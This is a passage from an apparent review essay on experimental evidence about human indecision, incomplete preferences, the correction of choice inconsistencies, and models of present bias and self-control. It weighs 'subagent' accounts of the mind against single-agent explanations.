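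Experiments with real goods gave similar results. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, showed students all 26 menus of two or more items that can be made from five headsets. Some had to choose from every menu, while others could select "I'm not choosing now". One student in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and then had to choose.

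Of the 154 students who were free to defer, 35% did so at least once, typically on about 12 of the 26 menus. Of all 154, 71% never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of the 128 students who had to choose every time. But people who make fewer choices have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated students who never contradicted themselves when choosing at random from the same menus. This shrank the gap from 14 percentage points to 4.

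They also compared two explanations of the deferrals. In the first, people have a single complete ranking. In the second, a model by team member Georgios Gerasimou, people choose an item only if they prefer it to everything else on the menu. A committee with vetoes behaves this way if it has no current option to fall back on. Gerasimou's model fitted better for 81% of the students who deferred, and perfectly for 30%. One student, for example, chose headset v over w and y, and z over w and y, but deferred whenever v and z were both on the menu.

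Menu size made almost no difference to how often people deferred. If two parts had unrelated rankings, they would agree on the best option in half of all pairs but in only one in five menus of five, so deferrals should have risen from 50% to 80%. If the parts instead agreed on an overall favourite and disagreed about the rest, deferrals might not rise, because a larger menu is more likely to include that favourite.

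*Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992), the best-known study of deferral, reported that people are more likely to postpone a decision, or to take the default, when the set of options grows or improves. UXmatters' *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Affect on Decision Making* (2011) gives the figures for one example. When people could either buy a Sony player or wait, 66% would buy and 34% would wait. When they could also buy a more expensive and sophisticated Aiwa, 27% would choose each player and 46% would wait.

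A committee can explain this. All its members may prefer a Sony to nothing, but if the Aiwa is added and one of them prefers it, neither player has unanimous support. Parts that take turns can't explain it, because any part that ranks waiting above both players also ranks it above the Sony alone, so adding the Aiwa can't increase the share of people who wait. A single agent might still have a good reason to wait, since finding two attractive players suggests there may be others worth looking for.

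### Indecision or indifference?

A person who says "don't know" might be indifferent between the options. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, measured how common indifference is by letting 138 students select as many items as they liked from 50 menus of gift cards. A student who selected everything on a menu received one of the items at random, and so risked getting a worse item unless they liked them all equally. On menus of two items, students selected both 16% of the time. A single ranking described the choices of 100 students reasonably well, and 83 of those students had at least one tie in their ranking.

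This design works for people who can rank all the options, even if some are tied. But someone who can't decide between a bookshop card and a restaurant card may also tick both, so ticking both doesn't show whether a person is undecided or indifferent. Slightly improving one card would help distinguish them, because an indifferent person would then tick only that card, while an undecided person might still tick both.

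Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, came close to running this test. Their participants chose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds on the same two prizes, or left the decision to a random device. The prizes stayed fixed across the series of choices, so the lottery became more or less attractive only as its known odds changed. Someone with a complete ranking should therefore be indifferent in at most one of these choices, but about half the participants used the random device more than once.

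Some people may like randomising, so Cettolin and Riedl ran a further experiment in which the random device cost a small amount to use. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of those who used it repeatedly were never willing to pay, as we would expect of people who have no preference. About a third always paid, which suggests that they wanted to randomise. If both proportions hold generally, roughly a quarter of people show the pattern that indicates incomplete preferences.

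### Other reasons for not choosing

People may be unable to rank two options even when no parts of them disagree. Cettolin and Riedl explain their results by proposing that people had several beliefs about the unknown odds, and would choose the bet or the lottery only if it was better under all of them. This is the same rule the committee uses, but its members are beliefs, and the person has only one set of goals.

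Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether unclear beliefs could explain their results. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said "don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When they told about 300 new participants the exact odds, 37% still said it at least once. Most of the indecision in this experiment therefore seems to come from people's attitudes to risk. That fits a model of a bold part and a cautious part better than a model of a person with unclear beliefs.

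Unclear beliefs don't seem to make forced choices less coherent either. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that people who had to divide money among three assets were as consistent when they didn't know some of the odds as when they knew them all. Someone with several beliefs can always judge each option by the most pessimistic one, which gives a complete ranking.

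Complexity is a more serious alternative explanation. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 other people comparisons that withheld some of the prizes or obscured them with unnecessary arithmetic, and 76% said "don't know" at least once. About half did so when the prizes included formulas such as 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1) with x and y unknown. Such formulas could puzzle someone whose mind did not have two parts. But the original gambles had only two prizes each, so complexity is unlikely to explain all of the 39%.

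If complexity is the problem, practice should help. Dhar (1997) found that people defer more when the options are about equally attractive, and that this effect shrank considerably after they practised making monetary trade-offs between them. The practice may have helped one person work out what they want, or it may have helped parts reach the sort of deal that Wentworth and Lorell describe. In the headset experiments, deferrals did not become rarer as people worked through the menus, which counts against both explanations. But among the students who had to choose every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu.

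Some people may defer to avoid the effort of deciding. Deferring cost little in the headset experiments because only one menu counted and only one student in four won anything. In the second experiment, a deferral cost at most 12.5p on average. Eight students deferred on all or nearly all of the menus. In the first experiment, 58 students deferred at least once when the menu contained a single headset. They had nothing to rank, so their behaviour shows that people defer for reasons other than being unable to compare options. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these 58 students out of the main analysis, and report that including them does not weaken the results.

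Effort can't be the whole explanation. If it were, hurrying people should make deciding harder and increase deferral. *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* reports five studies in which time pressure reduced deferral when the choice involved a lot of conflict, but not when it involved little. A committee model could explain this only if the committee changed its rule when time is short, perhaps by ignoring some vetoes.

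People may also defer because no option is good enough. Su (2023) describes a small experiment in which the average value of the options was the strongest predictor of deferral, ahead of their similarity. This fits a single agent who compares the options with a minimum standard. That explanation fits the Sony and Aiwa example less well, because adding a second attractive player doesn't make the first one worse.

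Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, can explain why people keep what they have. Suppose giving up a topping counts twice as much as gaining one. The pizza eater will then refuse to swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni, even when offered a small bonus. The committee model predicts the same behavior, but loss aversion can produce it in a person with only one set of goals.

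But loss aversion applies only when people have something to lose, so it doesn't explain why Nielsen and Rigotti's participants said they couldn't rank two gambles when they owned neither. It also doesn't explain why more of Tversky and Shafir's participants took the default when the set of options was enlarged, since an option worth giving up the default for is still worth it when a second option is added.

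### Conflict that looks like noise

Most experiments don't let people say that they are torn, and the usual statistical models have no place for it. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show what gets lost. In their model, a person has several priorities with different weights. Let s⁺ be the total weighted support for option A over B, and s⁻ the total for B over A. Two quantities then determine the person's state of mind:

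- the strength of feeling, r = s⁺ + s⁻
- the lead, κ = s⁺ − s⁻

If r is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If r reaches the threshold but the lead is small relative to r, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, they prefer the option with more support.

Suppose the woman with a job offer abroad and a sick father at home has support of 0.45 for going and 0.40 for staying, so r is 0.85 and the lead is 0.05. If the lead must be at least a quarter of r for her to decide, she needs a lead of about 0.21, so she is in conflict. Now suppose she is choosing between two brands of bottled water, with support of 0.05 for one and none for the other. The lead is again 0.05, but r is only 0.05. If r must reach 0.25 before she cares, she is indifferent.

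A standard choice model uses only the lead. With the logistic formula and the noise setting from Flanigan and Si's simulations, the probability of choosing the option with more support is

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × 0.05)) ≈ 62%

A researcher who saw only her forced choices about the job and the water would conclude that in both cases she had a slight preference and a lot of random error. Flanigan and Si prove that their family of models reduces to exactly these models of preference plus random error when both thresholds are zero and each priority judges every case separately. The parts are still there, but they combine into a weighted sum with noise.

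People in conflict may not follow the logistic formula when they have to choose. Flanigan and Si simulated people who tossed a coin, went by their most important priority, or picked the option most like themselves. A program that assumed ordinary noise in their choices misjudged the weights of their priorities by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. Programs that let the simulated people report indecision usually learned the weights much faster, and it hardly mattered whether the reports distinguished conflict from indifference. These results show that forced choices could hide conflict between priorities, but they don't show that this happens in real people, because the simulated people were designed to have several priorities.

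Interviews with real people also provide some evidence. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study about who should receive a kidney and found signs of indecision in 18. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependant, and another who would live 20 more years and had none. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said.

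In Nielsen and Rigotti's data, people tended to say "the same" about gambles with similar prizes and "don't know" about gambles with very different ones. The model can also explain this pattern, if the priorities conflict little over similar gambles and a lot over very different ones. But a single agent who finds it hard to compare very different things would produce it too.

Flanigan and Si write about priorities, not subagents, and their equations would be the same for either. Evidence of bargaining might distinguish the two. If a career part gave way to a family part over the job abroad in return for a later concession, the next hard choice should favor career more often than the career part's weight alone would predict. If priorities never bargain, there is no reason to expect this shift. A researcher could test for it by giving people a series of choices they have already said they can't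 make, and checking whether each decision makes the opposite one more likely next time.

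## Do people correct their inconsistencies when shown them?

In most of the experiments so far, people could contradict themselves without finding out. Telling them would help distinguish the models, as it would for the woman with three jobs. Someone who made a slip or saved effort should correct the inconsistency, while someone whose parts still disagree should often leave her choices as they are or reject the rule she has broken.

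Sotala's account complicates the test because it also predicts that people will correct themselves when no part objects. Whether or not people corrected themselves, the result would fit the account unless the researcher knew beforehand which people had conflicting parts. If parts take turns being in charge, whichever one is in charge when a person sees the inconsistency can settle it in its own favour, which looks the same as correcting a mistake.

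### Savage's second thoughts

In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais asked the statistician Leonard Savage to make two choices. In the best-known version, the first is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Savage, like many people, chose the certain money in the first and the chance of 500 million in the second.

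These answers violate a rule of Savage's own theory, the independence axiom. If two gambles share an outcome, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that outcome is. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay 100 million under both options in the first choice, and nothing under both options in the second, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter. For those tickets, the two choices are identical, because each is between 100 million on all eleven and 500 million on ten of them with nothing on the other. Savage reversed his second choice and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

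MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, looked for the same change of mind in 38 business people. They answered problems of this kind, read arguments on both sides and discussed their answers with the experimenter. Their answers moved towards the axioms, but an experimenter who explains a rule face to face may also persuade people to follow it.

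In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave each participant a written argument against their choice, instead of an interview, and then asked them to choose again. In the second round, 17 of the 29 participants made Allais's choices. Another group read and rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher but mostly chose as Savage recommended. Neither result is strong evidence, because the groups were small and no real money was at stake.

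### Letting people pick their own rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted to follow, rather than telling them which to follow. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

In the first, students saw each rule as a diagram of coloured circles, which stood for unknown lotteries paying between $0 and $30. They decided whether to have the rule applied automatically to a choice or to make the choice themselves. For example, a student who accepted transitivity and later chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C if that decision was selected for payment. The six standard rules included transitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the independence axiom.

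People might accept any rule an experimenter offers, or accept rules to avoid making a decision. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six "control axioms", each the opposite of a standard one. For example, the opposite of transitivity was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C rather than A. Students accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and the controls about 10%.

In the second stage, the students made 33 lottery choices from earlier experiments that had produced many violations. Accepting a rule did not help them obey it. They broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and those they had declined 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

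In the third stage, students saw each rule they had accepted on the screen beside their choices that broke it, with a neutral explanation of the mismatch. They could change their lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. Whatever they decided could count for payment.

| Rule | Violations shown | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both as they were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
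| Consistency (choose the same way every time) | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (swapping a shared component changes nothing) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence axiom | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance (take the gamble with better chances throughout) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
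| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six control axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, students did both or made a change that still broke the rule. When they restored consistency in just one of the two ways, they changed their lottery choices 79% of the time for the standard rules, but only 36% of the time for the controls. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, though they warn against assuming that all are.

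### Two rules out of six

Later work has repeated that conclusion more often than the warning. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) examined 86 later works that cite the experiment and found that 55 use it as evidence or motivation for treating violations as mistakes. They then reanalysed the data. The original comparison counts every violation separately, so it gives extra weight to students who made many and to rules with many questions. It also treats several answers from one student as if they came from different people.

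Bayle and colleagues instead calculated, for each student and rule, the share of violations that the student corrected by changing lottery choices. This share was significantly higher for the standard rule than for its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. For independence of irrelevant alternatives, students corrected an average of 71% of their violations of the standard rule (35 students) and 17% of their violations of its opposite (13 students).

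The other four rules did not all fail in the same way. Students corrected 79% of their violations of the consistency rule, the highest rate for any rule, but there were only seven violations of its opposite to compare them with, so that test had little chance of succeeding. The result for the independence axiom is more informative because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested it in an online experiment with 500 people. Participants changed their lotteries to fit the axiom in 31% of cases, and to fit its opposite in 31% too.

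Bayle and colleagues also ran a preregistered replication online with 451 Americans, using only independence of irrelevant alternatives. This time 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite. People who had accepted and broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference was statistically significant, but the standardised effect fell from about 1.30 in the original to 0.50. About half the sample was willing to let a deliberately silly rule choose for them, so many of them were probably confused or not paying attention. Even so, most violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives went uncorrected.

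These two rules matter most for subagent models. A majority vote among parts can break transitivity, and parts that score the options anew for each menu can break independence of irrelevant alternatives. If people willingly correct both kinds of violation, it looks less likely that their choices come from a stable set of competing parts. But Bayle and colleagues point out that two of the three transitivity questions contained an option that was clearly better than the others. Anyone who chose in a cycle on those questions had probably made a mistake, and correcting it is weak evidence of how they would treat a steady cycle of the kind that majority voting can produce.

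### Violations that survive an argument

Savage's argument doesn't persuade everyone. As Bayle and colleagues note, Humphrey and Kruse confirmed Slovic and Tversky's finding in larger experiments. In the first, 147 people in Germany made choices for real money, read an argument against their own choices and chose again. Sixty broke the independence axiom before reading the argument and 61 broke it afterwards.

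Many people did change their answers after reading the opposing argument. Of the 60 who had broken the axiom and read Savage's argument, 32 switched to obeying it. Of the 87 who had obeyed it and read Allais's argument, 33 switched to breaking it, 31 of them in the way Allais recommended. The switches in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Some people broke the axiom in the direction opposite to Allais's, for which nobody has offered a good reason. Sixteen people gave up that pattern and only two adopted it. People seem to abandon a violation more readily when there is no good reason for it.

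Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, built such reasons into the lotteries. In one of their questions, a random number decides which column pays:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is better by the dominance rule. Someone who hates regret may still choose the second, because in the last column the first pays nothing and the second pays €30.

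They left out the control axioms, whose presence may have made the standard rules look good by comparison. They also let all 237 people in the main experiment revise everything, including those who had never accepted a rule. A violation counted as a mistake if the person ended up accepting and obeying the rule, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these descriptions were intentional. The figure for transitivity was 73%.

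Much of the gap between this result and the earlier one comes from which people each study counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had accepted transitivity at the start, which makes rejection look rare because it leaves out people who reject the rule. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction, the intentional share fell from 73% to 43%.

But some of the cases counted as intentional may not have been. A person who declined a rule, broke it and then clicked through the revision stage without changing anything would count as intentional, while a mistake always required some action. People may also decline a rule they agree with because they like to choose for themselves. Better evidence of intent is that in 29% of the cases counted as intentional, the person had changed their mind about the rule itself.

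### What keeps the rest uncorrected?

Bayle and colleagues suspect that people leave some inconsistencies uncorrected because the rules are complex. Students most often left violations of dominance, the independence axiom and branch independence uncorrected, and all three rules involve mixing one lottery with another, at least as Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them. The students may not have understood what was wrong. In the online experiment, people who did better on questions about the instructions were indeed less likely to leave an inconsistency uncorrected than to drop the rule.

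Complexity explains another result from that experiment less well. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, changed their lottery choices to fit the independence axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. For people who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. If careful thought exposed the violation as an error, high scorers should have sided with the axiom more often than low scorers. Some high scorers may really reject the axiom, and some low scorers may have deferred to it without understanding it.

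A person doesn't need separate parts to have a real preference for breaking a rule. Someone with one set of goals can value certainty, or want to avoid regret, and knowingly accept the consequences. But that person should drop the rule. Keeping both the rule and the choices that break it looks most like inner disagreement, and the students in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study did this in 37% of cases. This doesn't necessarily mean that a principled part wants transitivity and an impulsive part wants the gamble.

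The control axioms undermine this interpretation. Students also left 33% of their violations of the controls in place, and it is hard to believe that many of them had a part that favored intransitivity. For transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, they left fewer violations of the real rule in place than of its opposite. Tiredness is a simpler explanation. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, which gave people more inconsistencies to review, they left 33% unchanged at the first opportunity for a given rule and 65% at the last.

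One participant's comment is also some evidence against lasting conflict. The participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose" and had all gone back to what the rule would pick. This person felt torn and then welcomed the correction. A rule can help a single undecided agent choose, but it can also settle a conflict between two evenly matched parts.

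### A test that measures conflict first

To separate these explanations, a researcher could have people rank job offers with fixed terms three times, by pay, by hours and by interest. Each person would then get some sets of three jobs for which a majority vote among their own rankings produces a cycle, and some for which it doesn't. The two kinds of set should be equally difficult, judged by how often people reverse their choice when they see the same pair twice in a session. Because the terms are fixed, regret over bad luck couldn't explain any cycles.

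The researcher would next show participants any cycles in their choices and test whether they understood the problem. Participants would have to actively choose whether to keep or change their answers, so that inaction couldn't be mistaken for conviction. If complexity causes the cycles, they should disappear among people who pass the test, whatever their earlier rankings. If voting among parts causes them, they should persist even in people who pass, but only in the sets where the rankings predicted a cycle. If a part with a veto is blocking the change, people who reported strong conflict beforehand should keep both the rule and the choices that break it. They should do this more when the rule is transitivity than when it is the absurd opposite, a difference that tiredness would not predict.

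If parts of the mind take turns in control, a researcher would need a second session to detect it. A week later, the researcher could show people their original choices again and ask them to resolve the inconsistency afresh. Someone who had corrected an error should correct it the same way again. But if a cautious part is in control with probability p on any day and a bold part otherwise, and each corrects the choices to suit itself, the two corrections will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% if the parts share control equally, and still 32% if one of them is in control on four days out of five.

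## Impatience and commitment: present and future selves

Someone may change her mind only because the options have moved closer in time. Suppose a student can spend her last £20 on a film tonight, which would give her 10 points of enjoyment, or on a concert next week, which would give her 15. She goes to the film. If the film were 25 weeks away and the concert 26, she would choose the concert. But when week 25 arrived, she would face the same choice as tonight, and she would go to the film.

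Random errors would make a person's choices inconsistent, but they wouldn't make her reliably give in at the last minute. The most widely used model explains this pattern with only a formula for how much less people care about later pleasures. Several economists have instead modeled it as a present self defeating a future one.

### A formula for giving in

In the standard economic model, a pleasure loses the same fraction of its value with each week of delay. If the discount factor, δ, is 0.99, it loses 1% a week. *Procrastination Talk* (2014) points out that in this model, anyone who prefers 10 units of pleasure now to 15 next week must also prefer 10 in 25 weeks to 15 in 26, but the student doesn't have that second preference.

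Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which the economist David Laibson applied to impulsiveness in the 1990s, adds a second number, β, for present bias. A pleasure u is worth u if it is immediate and β × δᵗ × u if it is t weeks away. If β is 0.55, the student's options are worth:

| | Film | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| Film tonight, concert next week | 10 | 0.55 × 0.99 × 15 = 8.2 |
| Film in week 25, concert in week 26 | 0.55 × 0.99²⁵ × 10 = 4.3 | 0.55 × 0.99²⁶ × 15 = 6.4 |

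Half a year ahead, β shrinks both outings equally and makes no difference to the choice. Tonight it shrinks only the concert.

What she does about this depends on whether she expects it. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) studied 1,248 members of an American gym and estimated that their average β was 0.55, but that they believed it was 0.84. If the student makes the same mistake, she expects the concert to be worth 12.5 to her on the night of the film. She therefore expects to wait for the concert and sees no reason to give her £20 to a friend for safe keeping. Economists call such people naive, and call people who know their own β sophisticated. Sophisticated people may pay to restrict their later choices, which is the sign of conflict that participants in the gambling experiments had no chance to show.

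People can misjudge their future selves without being in conflict with them. For example, they can misjudge how likely they are to remember a task, even though no part of them wants to forget it. Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, offered people a daily prize for ten days if they remembered to log in to a website. Beforehand, participants chose between this arrangement and a fixed chance of the prize, which revealed how likely they thought they were to remember. 56% were too optimistic, 29% were about right and 15% were too pessimistic.

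### A planner and a doer

Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model divides the person into two selves. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017) describes them as a myopic doer, who judges options only by their current utility, and a farsighted planner, who cares about lifetime utility. An early version of the model, Shefrin and Thaler's *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977), treats the person as an organisation and borrows from agency theory, which deals with problems like that of an employer who can't fully control an employee. The planner sets policy but depends on the doer to carry it out.

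Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, make the rule more exact. One patient long-run self faces a series of short-run selves, each of which lasts one period and cares only about that period. All the selves enjoy the same things and differ only in how much they care about the future. In each period, the long-run self can change what the short-run self wants before the short-run self acts, but this reduces the pleasure of both. In the simplest version, the reduction is γ times the immediate pleasure that the person gives up.

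Suppose γ is 0.82 for the student. The concert is worth 0.99 × 15 = 14.9, but resisting the film subtracts 0.82 × 10 = 8.2. That leaves 6.7, less than the film's 10, so she goes to the film. If she can decide half a year ahead, neither outing tempts the short-run self, so there is nothing to subtract and she picks the concert. In a single choice like this, the model always predicts the same choice as quasi-hyperbolic discounting if β = 1/(1 + γ), which here is 1/1.82 = 0.55.

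The two models make different predictions when a person has several chances to act. Fudenberg and Levine take an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in which someone has four weeks to write a report and the unpleasantness of writing it rises from 3 points in week one to 5, 8 and then 13. Suppose β is 0.5, δ is 1, and the writer is sophisticated. In week three she would put it off, because 8 is more than half of 13. In week two, knowing this, she would write it, because 5 is less than half of 13. In week one, knowing she would write it in week two, she puts it off, because 3 is more than half of 5.

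In the dual-self model, the matching γ is 1, which doubles the cost of writing the report before the deadline to 6, 10 or 16. The long-run self counts future costs in full, so she writes it in week one. Experimenters could easily check which week people choose, but Fudenberg and Levine knew of no relevant data.

The dual-self model's predictions depend on how long a short-run self lasts. A treat available tomorrow tempts a self that lasts a week but not one that lasts a day. In *Timing and Self‐Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) concede that the standard model is too sensitive to the timing of decisions, and show that the problem disappears if the short-run self cares a little about the future.

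Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, argues that the evidence supports a model of two systems in conflict at the same moment better than a model of successive selves who play a game and all reason perfectly. Shefrin helped to invent the planner-doer model, which is a two-system model, so this isn't a neutral verdict. But the successive-selves model does require a lot of reasoning from someone who can't get round to writing a report, since she must first work backwards from week four.

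### One agent who pays to resist

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a model in 2001 that has a cost of self-control but only one self. It describes how a person values a whole menu, knowing that she will have to choose from it later:

value of a menu = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here u measures how good an option is on reflection, v measures how tempting it is, and x and y range over the options on the menu. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v, and resisting a more tempting option lowers her utility.

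Suppose a salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and a cake has u = 6 and v = 3. A menu with only the salad is worth 10 to a diner. If the menu also has the cake, she still orders the salad, because its u + v is 10 and the cake's is 9, but resisting the cake lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. She would therefore give up as much as 3 points to eat somewhere that doesn't serve cake. A sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic discounter who was going to order the salad anyway wouldn't give up anything. Her willingness to give something up to remove an option she would have resisted is evidence that self-control itself lowers her utility, which present bias alone doesn't imply.

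Wanting to commit isn't evidence of a second self, because Gul and Pesendorfer's model explains it with only one. Fudenberg and Levine show that their dual-self model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms when the cost of self-control is proportional to the pleasure forgone. Outside that case, each model allows something the other doesn't. Gul and Pesendorfer let temptation differ from pleasure, so their agent can crave a cigarette she won't enjoy. In the dual-self model, only pleasure is tempting, but the cost of resisting can rise faster than the temptation does.

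If the effort of resisting temptation grows faster than the pleasure forgone, adding an option to a menu can change which of the existing options a person chooses. Suppose broccoli, frozen yoghurt and ice cream are worth 10, 7 and 0 in the long run and give immediate pleasure of 0, 1 and 3. Suppose also that the effort of resisting, which is subtracted from long-run value, is the square of the pleasure forgone. When the menu has only broccoli and yoghurt, broccoli is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and yoghurt 7, so the person chooses broccoli. With ice cream on the menu, broccoli falls to 10 − 9 = 1 and yoghurt to 7 − 4 = 3, so the person chooses yoghurt. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms rule it out. If the effort were proportional to the pleasure forgone, adding ice cream would reduce the value of broccoli and yoghurt by the same amount and leave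 their order unchanged.

If self-control gets disproportionately harder as temptation grows, more people choosing between lottery tickets for fruit and for cake should choose fruit when the chance of getting any dessert is low, because there is less to resist. Under Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, the chance shouldn't matter. In *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, Fudenberg and Levine also use increasingly difficult self-control to explain the Allais paradox, in which people make choices that Savage regarded as errors.

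The best evidence that self-control gets harder as mental effort increases comes from a 1999 experiment by Shiv and Fedorikhin. People memorised a number and then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. When the real desserts were in front of them, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. When they saw only photographs, the figures were 45% and 42%. If memory and self-control draw on the same limited resource, a longer number should make the cake harder to resist. But Fudenberg and Levine admit that a quasi-hyperbolic discounter whose β falls when she is busy would choose the same way.

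None of these tests can show whether a person has two selves or one. Fudenberg and Levine prove that, under their assumptions, the game between the selves always has the same outcome as a single person's maximisation problem, and they say that readers can equally well think of one self with two subsystems. Evidence for a second self must therefore come from something other than choices, such as brain imaging, which a later section covers.

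### Who buys commitment?

Someone whose preferences will never change has no reason to limit their future options, so economists have often treated demand for commitment as a sign of inner conflict. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account that restricted access to their own savings. About 28% opened one, and after a year the average balance of everyone offered the account had risen by 81 percentage points more than the control group's. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience over immediate trade-offs than over future ones were more likely to open the account, as the theory predicts.

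Money is awkward to use in tests of impatience because people can receive it on one day and spend it on another. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people divide tedious work between dates instead. Participants showed little present bias about money, but they put off more work when the first date was that day than when they had planned in advance. Those who did this most were more likely to choose a binding commitment. This is good evidence that some people foresee their reversals and want to prevent them.

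Carrera and colleagues tested this interpretation by offering gym members contracts to go more and contracts to go less. In the first kind, members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more than the certain one, so the only sensible reason to take it is to make oneself go. It was accepted by 64% of members when the target was 8 visits, 49% when it was 12 and 32% when it was 16. In the second kind, members received the conditional $80 only if they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less.

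The contracts did not appeal most to people who showed inner conflict in other ways. This counts against an explanation that a defender of subagents could give, in which a sporty part signs one contract and a lazy part the other. Carrera and colleagues measured conflict separately, by how much people valued a push to go to the gym. Someone who expects to make 8 visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at more, she must also value the push to go. On average, people valued that push at between $1.78 and $3.00 per extra visit, but those who valued it highly were no more likely to take the contracts. Take-up was also unrelated to β, real or perceived. Carrera and colleagues think people often misjudge what such an offer is worth to them, whether it is for more visits or fewer. They found that neither confusion between the two kinds of contract nor inattention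 explained the results.

So the gym members did have a self-control problem, and on average they partly knew it, but taking a contract was a poor indicator of who had the problem. Members who took the contracts to exercise more also ended up worse off by an estimated $8 to $19 on average, depending on the exercise target.

Savings contracts can go wrong in the same way. In the field experiment in *When Commitment Fails*, low-income clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for abandoning it, and 55% defaulted and lost money. The penalties may have been too low to work, as one would expect from people who think their β is 0.84 when it is 0.55.

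Some people may commit themselves for reasons other than weak will. *Conquering the inner couch potato* let participants commit in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. They often did so, but a model in which people commit to boost their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they commit to guard against a failure of willpower.

### Discounting without delay

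Noise may also produce much of the evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, meaning that they show great impatience over short delays and much less impatience per month over long ones. In a typical experiment, people state what sum today would be as good as, say, $50 in a year, and researchers infer their impatience from the answers. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting and the dual-self model are both attempts to explain this pattern.

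In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value immediate payments that required the same arithmetic as delayed ones. One example was "$50 shrunk 12 times", where each shrinking takes off 4%. The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹² = $30.64, and even a myopic self has no reason to prefer a different one. But people valued payments too low after a few shrinkings and too high after many. This hyperbolic pattern was 86% as strong as with real delays. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic formula to these answers gave a β of 0.85, even though β is meant to capture present bias and none of the payments were delayed.

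People tended to make similar errors in both tasks, with a correlation of 0.34 between matched questions. When the delays were real, people who were sure of their answers and gave the same ones twice showed the pattern only about a tenth as strongly as everyone else. Enke and colleagues conclude that valuation errors cause at least 90% of it. That figure is probably too precise, since confident, consistent people may also feel differently about waiting. But the pattern also grew stronger when the researchers wrote the sums or dates as algebra, which a dislike of waiting can't explain. An earlier version of the paper, *Complexity and Time* (2023), also attributes intransitive choices over time to complexity.

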